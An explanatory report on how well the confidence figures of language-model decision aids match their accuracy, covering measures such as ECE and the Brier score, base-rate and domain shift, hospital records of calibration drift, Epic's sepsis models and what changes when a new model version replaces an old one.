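# Calibration drift in language-model decision aids: unfamiliar domains, model updates and revalidation

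## What is calibrated confidence, and how is it measured?

Calibration is how closely a system's confidence in its answers matches the share of those answers that are right. Statisticians and weather forecasters worked out how to measure it decades ago. It matters for language models because organisations now use them as decision aids, software that answers questions, drafts assessments or sorts reports for a person who then has to act. Many of these aids can show a figure such as "90% confident" beside each result.

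A staff officer might have two hundred machine-written answers about roads, fuel stocks and unit locations to clear before a briefing. The officer reads every answer marked below 90% and passes the rest unread. This rule is sensible only if about nine in ten of the answers marked 90% are right. A hundred unread answers at that mark then add about ten errors to the briefing, and the officer can decide whether ten is tolerable. If only eight in ten are right, the briefing contains twenty errors, but the answers look the same on the screen. Confidence that is too low is less harmful, but if an aid marks answers at 70% when 95% of them are right, the officer spends time reading answers that didn't need checking.

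### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Under the standard definition, a system is calibrated if a fraction *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *p* are correct (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer cannot be called calibrated. It is separate from accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right, and from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the exact confidence values.

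Suppose two aids each answer the same 100 questions and each get 70 right. Aid A marks every answer 70%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its marks can't separate right answers from wrong ones because they are all the same. Aid B marks its right answers 99% and its wrong answers 95%. Its discrimination is perfect, because every right answer ranks above every wrong one, but its average confidence of 97.8% is almost 28 points higher than its accuracy. Under the 90% rule, the officer reads only answers marked below 90%, which means all of Aid A's and none of Aid B's, so Aid B's 30 errors end up in the briefing. Aid B is still much easier to fix, because anyone who had checked a batch of its answers could raise the cut-off to 97% and catch every error, while no cut-off would separate Aid A's errors from its right answers.

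Real models can be much like Aid B. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, and then attempt them. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). The stated chances were far too high, though they were still useful for ranking the problems. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. (Researchers call this measure of discrimination AUROC; 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.) The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. The ranking figure is uncertain because there were only nine successes and some of the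 problems shared a proof strategy, but the gap between 62% and 10% is far too large for these limitations to explain.

### Where the number comes from

A language model has no built-in measure of confidence, so developers derive one from token probabilities, the model's own written estimate, or agreement among repeated answers. These methods can give different confidence levels for the same answer.

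A model writes text in small pieces called tokens, computing a probability for every candidate before it chooses each one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. Researchers often take the geometric mean instead, so that long answers do not score low just because they are long. The probability of a wording only indirectly indicates whether the answer is right, and it changes with the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the surrounding prompt. Average token confidence went from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 inside the prompt that had produced the answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, encountered another problem when models write out their reasoning. Once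 the reasoning contains a sentence like "therefore the answer should be C", the probability of the letter C largely reflects that sentence.

Verbalised confidence is a probability that the model writes out because the prompt asks for one. It adds almost nothing to the cost and works with any model that accepts text, but the result depends heavily on how the prompt asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small open models for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer and a two-point penalty for a wrong one. The three formats ranked the answers quite differently, with a correlation of at most 0.25 between any two, which suggests that they did not measure the same quantity. Of 15,000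 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and in more than a quarter of those cases the same model passed on the question when points were at stake. The largest of these models had 7 billion parameters, so the effect may be milder in commercial systems. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that six open models stated about 18 points more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the identical answer presented as the user's.

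Confidence can be measured by agreement among repeated answers, without asking the model to report it. The aid runs the same question ten times, for example, groups the replies that mean the same thing, and takes the share in the largest group as its confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists the cost of *k* answers as *k* times that of a single call. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, agreement was about twice as good as verbalised confidence at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. But a model that makes the same mistake every time gets full confidence by this measure. On 50 questions from GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.31 between agreement and correctness, against 0.21 for verbalised confidence. With so few questions the difference could be noise, and neither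 signal was reliable enough to be used alone to decide when a model should decline to answer.

Most customers can reach a commercial model only through an API (an application programming interface, through which one program sends requests to another), and they can now get less information that way than before. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still documents an option that returns the log-probability of each token and of up to 20 alternatives. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove that option unless they turn reasoning off, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that, for requests written for OpenAI's software, the log-probability setting is ignored and the corresponding response field is always empty. Google added log-probabilities to Gemini in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*) and later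 withdrew them. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether their absence was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*), the reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them.

Customers of a leading model can therefore use only verbalised confidence and agreement between repeated answers. Measuring agreement takes some extra engineering, because Anthropic's compatibility layer returns one answer per request, so ten samples require ten requests. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can also use token probabilities.

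### Reliability diagrams, ECE and the Brier score

Whatever the source of the confidence figure, measuring calibration takes one more thing for each answer: a verdict of right or wrong. In a headquarters that verdict may take weeks to arrive. Once it has, an analyst sorts the answers into bands by confidence and compares each band's average confidence with its share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots the comparison, with confidence along the bottom and the share right up the side. The points of a calibrated system lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence and points above it mean underconfidence. The bands that Khaitan and colleagues report for the open problems look like this:

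| Stated chance of solving | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

Every band lies far below the diagonal. The share of problems solved rises with the stated chance until the top band, which contains only one problem and so provides almost no evidence. This is a problem because a rule like the officer's relies on that band.

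Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. It takes the gap in each band, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by the number of answers in it. Suppose someone has checked 100 of the officer's answers. The aid marked 50 of them at 90%, and 40 of those were right, so that band's accuracy is 80% and its gap is 0.10. It marked the other 50 at 60%, and 30 were right, so the gap there is 0. Each band holds half the answers:

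ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05

The five-point error is more serious than it sounds, because it comes entirely from the 90% band, whose answers the officer passes without reading. Ten of the fifty answers in that band are wrong, while a 90% label implies about five. Fifty is a small sample, though, and a model that really was right 90% of the time would get at least ten wrong in about one such sample out of forty.

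ECE also doesn't show whether an aid is overconfident or underconfident, and it changes slightly with the choice of bands. A more serious weakness is that Aid A gets a perfect score of 0 by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its average success rate.

The Brier score does not use confidence bands. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. For an answer marked 90%, the squared difference is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule because a system gets its best expected score by stating the true probability.

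For the officer's 100 answers the Brier score is 0.205, and a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 shows where this comes from:

- *Uncertainty* reflects the overall success rate of 70%, and contributes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
- *Resolution* measures how far the bands' accuracies (80% and 60%) spread around that 70%. It is a form of discrimination and earns a deduction of 0.01.
- *Reliability* is the squared calibration gap, 0.5 × 0.10² = 0.005.

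The Brier score is therefore 0.21 − 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.205. Relabelling the 90% band as 80% would eliminate the calibration error but improve the Brier score by only 0.005. Someone who watched only the Brier score could easily miss a fault that doubles the errors in the officer's unread pile.

The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. Ghosh and colleagues could directly compare verbalised confidence with agreement among ten answers on 842 test questions. Verbalised confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Verbalised confidence had the lower ECE largely because it stayed near the average success rate of 28%, as Aid A does.

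A useful baseline for the Brier score is 0.1875, the expected result of guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and got scores from 0.103 to 0.367. Five models scored above 0.1875, which is worse than guessing. The test is deliberately hard, since a quarter of its questions concern facts that a model has no way of finding out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Still, a calibrated system could have stated 25% confidence on those questions and matched the baseline on them.

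### What an overall figure hides

The 90% band in the worked example shows one way an average can mislead. An average can also hide differences between subjects, even when the ECE is exactly zero. Suppose an aid marks 1,000 answers at 90% confidence. Of these, 900 concern logistics, where 828 are right (92%), and 100 concern a subject new to the staff, where 72 are right (72%). In total, 900 of the 1,000 answers are right, which matches the stated 90% exactly. The aid is overconfident by 18 points on the new subject, but slight underconfidence on the much larger number of logistics answers cancels this out in the average.

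A small average calibration gap can hide much larger gaps within subgroups. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined a predictor that estimates early in an AI agent's run whether the run will succeed. The pooled calibration gaps were 0.017 for predictions of success and 0.042 for predictions of failure, after a correction for how common each outcome was. Three of the subgroups in those averages had gaps of 0.142, 0.111 and 0.105.

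The obvious remedy is to report reliability by subject. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) does this for 39 topic groups and gives the worst topic's error alongside the mean. This remedy has limits. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) points out that the strong guarantees in this line of work hold when someone has specified the relevant subgroups in advance, and a headquarters may not know which of its questions form the difficult group until it sees the errors.

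### How well calibrated current models are

Studies from 2026 find that language models are overconfident on average, especially on hard questions. The eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested stated 88% confidence and got 79% of answers right. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within one year, they put their chances of being right at 34.2%, compared with 9.6% based on life tables. With a margin of 20 years they were underconfident, putting their chances at 80.5% compared with 92.0%. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but the open-problem results for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra also suggest overconfidence. There are exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which was underconfident on all four of the question types that ffrench-Constant and colleagues used.

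### What can change after deployment

Buyers will probably have to measure calibration themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and OLMo 3, and found no calibration figures. Each measurement applies only to the system and cases tested. Calibration drift is a change in calibration after deployment, and many parts of a deployed aid can cause it.

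A language-model decision aid is built around the model's weights, the numbers set by training. It also has a system prompt (standing instructions that the user usually never sees), a retrieval step that fetches documents for the model to draw on, filters that screen requests and answers, and the serving software that runs the system. OpenAI's reference lists separate settings for developer instructions, web search, moderation and reasoning effort, so a developer can change any of them and keep the same model name. Users supply the questions, which no vendor controls.

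Drift therefore has two causes, changes in the model and changes in the cases. Any change to the weights, system prompt, retrieval, filters or serving software is a model update. A clerk may load new maps for retrieval because the ground has changed, but this is still a model update, because the model now receives different text for the same question. Test results from before a model update describe a different system from the one now in use.

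The cases change when staff use the aid in a new region or for a new kind of task, or when events change the right answer to an old question. Researchers call the resulting difference between the cases tested and the cases met in use "domain shift". The earlier results still hold for the cases tested, but those cases no longer represent the ones the aid handles. In the example of the 1,000 answers, if the new subject grew from a tenth of the workload to half, while the model and its accuracy on each subject stayed the same, the answers marked 90% would be right 82% of the time.

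## Why does a fixed model's confidence mislead in a new domain or a changed world?

A decision aid marks an answer 90% because similar answers were right about nine times in ten in the cases that shaped it. If the cases change and the model does not, the same calculation still produces 90%, even if such answers are no longer right that often. The kind of change determines how wrong the figure becomes and whether the aid also gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

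### New inputs, new base rates, new meanings

For example, an aid might read surveillance reports (*x*) and estimate the chance of an attack within 24 hours. The truth (*y*) is whether an attack occurs in that time.

The aid may receive new kinds of input. For example, the headquarters may take an aid trained on drone footage of open desert and use it in a forest, where most reports come from foot patrols. The mix of evidence, *p(x)*, then changes. Statisticians call this covariate shift if the true link from evidence to attack stays the same. A model that had learned that link for every possible report would stay calibrated after the move, but a real model has learned it only where it had examples. Elsewhere it extrapolates, and ordinary training does little to lower its confidence there.

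The base rate may change instead. Attacks look the same as before but become rarer or more common, so *p(y)* changes while *p(x|y)*, the distribution of evidence for each outcome, stays the same.

The same evidence may also change meaning, so that *p(y|x)* changes. People who maintain deployed models often call this concept drift. For example, an opponent who realises that fuel trucks near the front reveal a planned attack can start parking empty ones there as decoys.

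Real events tend to combine these kinds of change. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, groups the causes into changes in technology, population and behaviour. When a hospital replaces its records software, the same facts reach the model in a new format, which is a change of input. When a celebrity's diagnosis makes the news, more people come in to ask about the disease, which changes both who the patients are and how often doctors find the disease.

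### What a new base rate does to a 90% warning

The base-rate case is the only one of the three with an exact answer. Suppose the aid learned in an active sector where an attack followed half of all days, or 100 days out of 200. One pattern of reports, with fuel trucks moving up and radio traffic dying away, appeared on 90 of those 100 days and 10 of the other 100. An attack therefore followed 90 of the pattern's 100 appearances, so the aid's 90% confidence was correct.

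The headquarters then moves the aid to a quiet sector, where an attack follows on one day in ten. Of 200 days there, 20 come before an attack and 180 do not. The pattern appears at the same rate in each group as before, on 18 of the 20 days before an attack and 18 of the 180 others. The aid still shows 90% for each of these 36 warnings, but half of them are false.

The general rule is easiest to write in odds, the chance of yes divided by the chance of no, so that 90% is 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack given the evidence equal the prior odds (the base rate written as odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence appears before an attack than at other times. Here that ratio is 90% ÷ 10% = 9. Since attacks look the same in both sectors, the ratio is the same in both, and dividing one sector's equation by the other's removes it:

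new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

The old odds are 9, the old prior odds are 1 (a 50% base rate) and the new prior odds are 1/9 (a 10% base rate). The new odds are 9 × 1/9 = 1, or 50%. The same sum for other figures gives:

| Confidence shown, calibrated at a 50% base rate | True chance at a 10% base rate | True chance at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 8% |
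| 70% | 21% | 2% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |

The aid can also be underconfident. An aid trained in the quiet sector shows a 50% chance of attack for the same pattern. If attacks there increase to half of all days, the true chance is 90%, but the aid still shows 50%, so a commander who acts only on warnings above 70% does nothing.

A change in the base rate multiplies every case's odds by the same number, so the ranking of cases stays the same, and so does AUROC. Anyone who monitors only discrimination will therefore see no problem with the aid. Staff who knew both base rates could correct the figures by multiplying the odds by a single factor, but the rate of attacks in a new sector is usually one of the things they hoped to learn from the aid.

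Unlike a change in the base rate, decoys make the aid worse at separating attack days from the rest. If the opponent's empty trucks make the pattern appear in the active sector, where the base rate is 50%, on 60 of the 100 days without an attack, up from 10, the pattern now appears 150 times and an attack follows 90 times. The true probability of an attack when the pattern appears is therefore 60%. Correcting for the base rate will not help, because it has not changed.

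A general language model has no single old base rate to divide out, because it was not trained on one well-defined set of cases. The rule fits it better when *y* is whether the model's answer is right, because the base rate is then the model's accuracy. Suppose a model is calibrated on questions it answers with 80% accuracy, and staff start asking harder questions, which it answers with 50% accuracy. If the distribution of confidence among right answers stays the same, and so does the distribution among wrong answers, an answer marked 90% is now right 69% of the time. A model could avoid this by lowering its confidence as the questions get harder, and experiments can test whether it does.

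### Early experiments on graded shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the classic experiment, which predates modern language models, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained neural networks to sort inputs into fixed categories, measured their calibration on familiar data, and then altered the data by controlled amounts. They rotated handwritten digits by increasing angles and applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each to the photographs in two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In a set of 37 million records of online adverts, they scrambled a growing share of the category labels. For text, they trained a network on posts from ten internet newsgroups and tested it on posts from ten others.

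They compared a plain network with several methods for making its confidence more reliable. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen to calibrate the network on familiar data. An ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points. Dropout switches off random parts of one network on each run and averages the predictions from many runs.

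Temperature scaling worked well on familiar and mildly distorted images, but its advantage shrank as the distortions grew. Across all the distorted versions of CIFAR-10, its median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.049, compared with 0.127 for the plain network and 0.037 for the ensemble. Its upper-quartile ECE was 0.180, compared with 0.110 for the ensemble. On the advert data, temperature scaling made calibration worse, with a median ECE of 0.113 compared with 0.097 for the plain network. Accuracy and calibration worsened under every method as the shift increased, and good calibration on familiar data did not usually carry over to shifted data. For the adverts, most of the deterioration in the Brier score came from its reliability term, which measures calibration.

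A test on DNA comes closer to the problem of a unit that nobody has seen before. Ovadia and colleagues tested networks trained to recognise ten classes of bacteria, and mixed in sequences from 60 classes that were not in the training data. The networks could name only the original ten classes, so every answer they gave for the new ones was wrong. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

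These networks were small and narrow by present standards, so we can't infer much about a current language model from the size of their errors. But with current models too, good results on familiar data can be a poor guide to which method will work well elsewhere.

### Language models on harder and less familiar questions

Testing a language model for domain shift is harder because few people outside the vendor know what text it was trained on, and therefore which questions are new to it. Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the type of question fixed and varying only its difficulty. Their LifeEval test gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely its guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real probability for any guess.

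As described earlier, the models were on average underconfident at the 20-year margin and overconfident at the one-year margin. As the margin narrowed and the task became harder, their real chance of success fell by 82 points, but their stated confidence fell by only 46, a little over half as much as it should have.

Some models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than others. The researchers calculated a coefficient for how fast each model's overconfidence grew as the best achievable chance of success fell. A coefficient of 0 means confidence falls as much as that chance does, and 1 means confidence doesn't change at all. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. Its stated confidence averaged about 80%, largely regardless of the margin, while its real chance of success averaged 53%. The six chat models averaged 0.732, and the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length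 before they answer, averaged 0.168.

Part of that advantage may come from memory. Life tables are public, and Michael and colleagues used another model to check whether answers drew on specific figures from them. It found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from GPT-o3. If a model has memorised the table, its good calibration there is little evidence that it will be well calibrated on a subject it wasn't trained on. Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 still had a coefficient of 0.180 when only 0.1% of its answers showed strong signs of using those figures.

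In the same study, the models also answered ordinary exam questions, and the results show what can happen when a fixed model moves between subjects. The table compares results on 173 reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and 86 logic puzzles from the LSAT, the law school entrance exam.

| Model | Reading: stated confidence | Reading: share right | Logic: stated confidence | Logic: share right |
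|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 93% | 86% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86% | 92% | 90% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 99% | 71% | 45% |
| GPT-o3 | 76% | 98% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

Someone who had tested GPT-4o only on the reading questions would have found it underconfident and might have adjusted its confidence figures upwards. On the logic puzzles, it was more confident than on the reading questions but got little more than a third right. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence was 11 points lower on the puzzles, but its accuracy was more than 50 points lower. The last two models avoided overconfidence because they could solve the puzzles, so these results don't show how confident they would be on puzzles they couldn't solve. A much stronger 2026 model faced that situation with the open problems in geometric analysis described earlier, and it was heavily overconfident.

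This is decent evidence that language models adjust their confidence too little when questions get harder, and that the size and even the direction of the error can differ between subjects. It is weaker evidence about specialist work, because law-school puzzles and research mathematics are both unusual, and nobody in either study calibrated a model in one field and then tested it in another. The best records of how fixed models perform after deployment come from hospitals.

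### What hospitals have recorded

Hospital risk models take measurements, such as age, blood results and medication, and return the probability of some event. Most are not language models, but they are useful for this question because hospitals record what happened to each patient afterwards.

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, used 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to build seven models that predicted which patients would suffer sudden kidney damage during their stay. They then tested the models, without updating them, on each of the next nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients but increasingly overstated the risk. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, report that in that study AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75,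 while the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

This resembles the quiet sector example, except that the rate fell gradually. By the formula, the falling rate alone would multiply the odds by 0.79, turning a calibrated 20% into 16.5%. Davis and colleagues found that changes in the injury rate were strongly linked to the growing overprediction. They also found that the models drifted differently, and that these differences coincided with changes in how individual measurements related to the outcome. Overprediction grew steadily in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and neural network models, which can fit more complicated patterns.

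Other data show the opposite pattern, so we can't assume that any type of model is safe. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of medical forecasting models, describes a study by Iwagami and colleagues of hospital readmissions. In it, plain logistic regression stayed calibrated over time, while the calibration of tree-based models, including random forests, worsened.

EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after a heart operation. Van Calster and colleagues cite its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, so by the end the model predicted 2.7 deaths for each one that occurred. A falling base rate alone cannot explain this, because there would have been fewer high-risk patients and the average prediction would have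 fallen too. Patients must have had more of the risk factors the model uses, and patients with the same predicted risk must have become more likely to survive.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides the most detailed recent record. It follows four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which the organisation did not change the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds. The calibration slope in the table is 1 when predicted risks are spread as widely as real ones. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, overestimating high risks and underestimating low ones.

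| System | AUROC: before use, first six months, later | Calibration slope: before use, first six months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A: patients getting worse on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: risk estimated from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

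In systems A and B, calibration worsened within six months, while ranking ability barely changed. System D lost ranking ability from the start, so calibration does not always decline first.

Missing and late data probably caused the loss of calibration. They were much more closely associated with it than shifts in the patients' demographics, which had little connection. For example, recent vital signs were absent more often, or a laboratory result was still pending when the system ran, so the model had less data on similar patients. A change in the event rate doesn't explain the loss in system A, where the rate stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. By the base-rate formula, a change that small moves a calibrated 20% by less than a percentage point. A headquarters' decision aid would likewise have less data if its drone feed started dropping out, even if no one had moved to a new sector. These are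 associations from a single organisation, in a study by one author with the systems anonymised, so the explanation needs confirmation elsewhere.

Some shifts in calibration don't matter to the people using the model. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) found that ranking stayed stable but calibration shifted in models for delirium and sepsis. An analysis that weighed correct alerts against false ones, over a range of alert thresholds, still found no loss of clinical usefulness. If an officer reads every answer with a confidence below 90%, a drop from 95% to 91% changes nothing, but a drop from 91% to 87% adds an answer for the officer to read.

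A model can rank patients well but be poorly calibrated at a new site, just as it can after time has passed. The thyroid cancer model in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* kept an excellent AUROC of about 0.90 on an outside group of patients. But its calibration slope was 0.304, and only about 61 events happened for every 100 it predicted.

### A vendor's sepsis model at a new site

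In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital records software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

Most of their figures measure discrimination. AUROC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. With alerts set to trigger at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. From these counts, about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. The researchers judged calibration to be poor from plots, but gave no number for it in their summary. Correcting the probabilities would not have fixed this model, because it would still have ranked patients badly.

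The study also doesn't show drift. Nobody had earlier tested the model at Michigan and found it sound, so it may never have worked well there. Some of the gap with Epic's results may come from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Two headquarters could likewise disagree about whether a night of probing fire was an attack, and the same aid would then have two different accuracy records.

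Later tests of the first version gave very uneven results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside studies, which is from slightly worse than chance to strong. A further analysis of 77,000 patients, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), raised the concern that the model's predictions may partly have reflected what doctors already suspected, because some of the information it used came from treatments they order once they suspect sepsis.

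Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four US health systems over 227,091 patient encounters. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, better than the old version at every site. But the cut-off score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, even though both had tuned the model on their own patients. The share of flagged patients who had sepsis ranged from 13% to 26%.

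Together, the studies of Epic's models provide strong evidence that discrimination and useful cut-offs vary between sites, but much less evidence about calibration. The 2026 study, like the 2021 one, assessed calibration with plots, and its main results include no numerical measure of it.

### Military and intelligence questions

No public study appears to have measured the calibration of a language-model aid on military or intelligence questions. The exams, life tables and hospital records above are substitutes, and they probably understate the problem. An opponent, unlike a disease, may study the aid and adapt to it. This makes a change of meaning, which no base-rate correction can repair, more likely in war than in medicine.

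Forecasting contests are the nearest substitute with real outcomes. Contestants, human or machine, give probabilities for questions such as whether a ceasefire will still hold on a given date, and the organisers later record what happened. Anyone with the forecasts and outcomes can draw a reliability diagram. Leaderboard position is less informative about calibration because contests usually rank contestants by something like the Brier score, and a forecaster with good discrimination can do well on that even if its 90% forecasts come true only 80% of the time.

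Even a calibration diagram from a forecasting contest would need care before a headquarters relied on it. Contest organisers pick questions whose answers are uncertain but can later be settled from public sources. Headquarters staff often ask about hidden facts in the present, such as where a brigade is, and warnings concern rare events. Suppose that 40% of a contest's questions resolve as yes and that an aid's forecasts are perfectly calibrated on them. In a sector where an attack follows on 2% of days, the base-rate formula adjusts the aid's 90% forecast to 22%. The aid might already allow for this by inferring that the sector is quiet, but contest results alone would not show whether it does.

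### Why drift goes unseen

All the studies above depend on knowing what was true. In day-to-day use, that knowledge comes late. For the four systems that Kopanitsa followed, outcomes took one to three days on the acute wards and up to eight weeks in the outpatient clinics. Meanwhile, each system kept producing scores that nobody could yet check. It may take much longer to learn whether an intelligence assessment was right, and sometimes nobody ever finds out.

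The outcomes that do arrive are a biased sample. Under the officer's 90% rule, staff catch errors mostly among the low-confidence answers. The answers marked 90%, whose calibration matters most, go largely unchecked until one causes trouble.

Acting on a warning can also change the outcome or the record of it. If a commander reinforces a position because of a warning and no attack comes, the log can't show whether the warning was false or the reinforcement prevented the attack. Similarly, Wong and colleagues point out that sepsis alerts may have led doctors to order more of the cultures and antibiotics that the study's definition of sepsis relied on, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which is some reassurance. The definition also missed any patient with sepsis whom nobody treated.

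When an aid gives few warnings, staff take even longer to notice that its confidence has become misleading. Ten resolved warnings will usually reveal a large drop, such as from 90% correct to 50%. If the aid were still right 90% of the time, six or fewer of the ten would be correct only about once in 80 tries. A fall from 90% to 80% doubles the errors but is much harder to detect. Staff would need roughly 70 resolved warnings for a four-in-five chance of detecting it, if they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. At five warnings a month, each taking a month to resolve, that would take about 15 months, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

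Some signs of trouble can be measured without knowing whether the model's answers were correct. In Kopanitsa's data, missing inputs and slow feeds appeared before or alongside the loss of calibration, and they could be counted the same day. A headquarters could likewise track how many reports arrive late, or how many questions concern places and units that were absent from the original tests. Such counts show that the cases have changed, but not whether answers given with 90% confidence are now right 85% or 50% of the time. They would also miss the decoy trucks, because those reports arrive on time, complete and in the usual format.

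## What happens to calibration when a new model version replaces the old one?

Replacing a model can make calibration better or worse, and the new version's accuracy doesn't reliably show which has happened. Staff who keep their old working rules therefore take a risk. For example, if the officer still reads only the answers marked below 90%, the new version's confidence scores determine which answers go unread.

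### A more accurate version with more unread errors

Suppose the headquarters asks the old and new versions of its aid the same 100 questions and checks every answer. Each version uses only two confidence levels, 90% and 65%.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers marked 90% | 60 (54 right) | 90 (78 right) |
| Answers marked 65% | 40 (26 right) | 10 (7 right) |
| Accuracy | 80% | 85% |
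| Errors the officer passes unread | 6 | 12 |
| Errors among the answers the officer reads | 14 | 3 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 0.035 |
| Brier score | 0.145 | 0.126 |

The new version makes 15 errors instead of 20, but 12 of them are in answers marked 90%, which go into the briefing unread. The old version made six such errors. Three of the six extra errors arise because the new version marks more answers 90%. It marks 90 of them, and even a perfectly calibrated version would get nine of those wrong. The other three come from overconfidence, because only 87% of the answers marked 90% are right.

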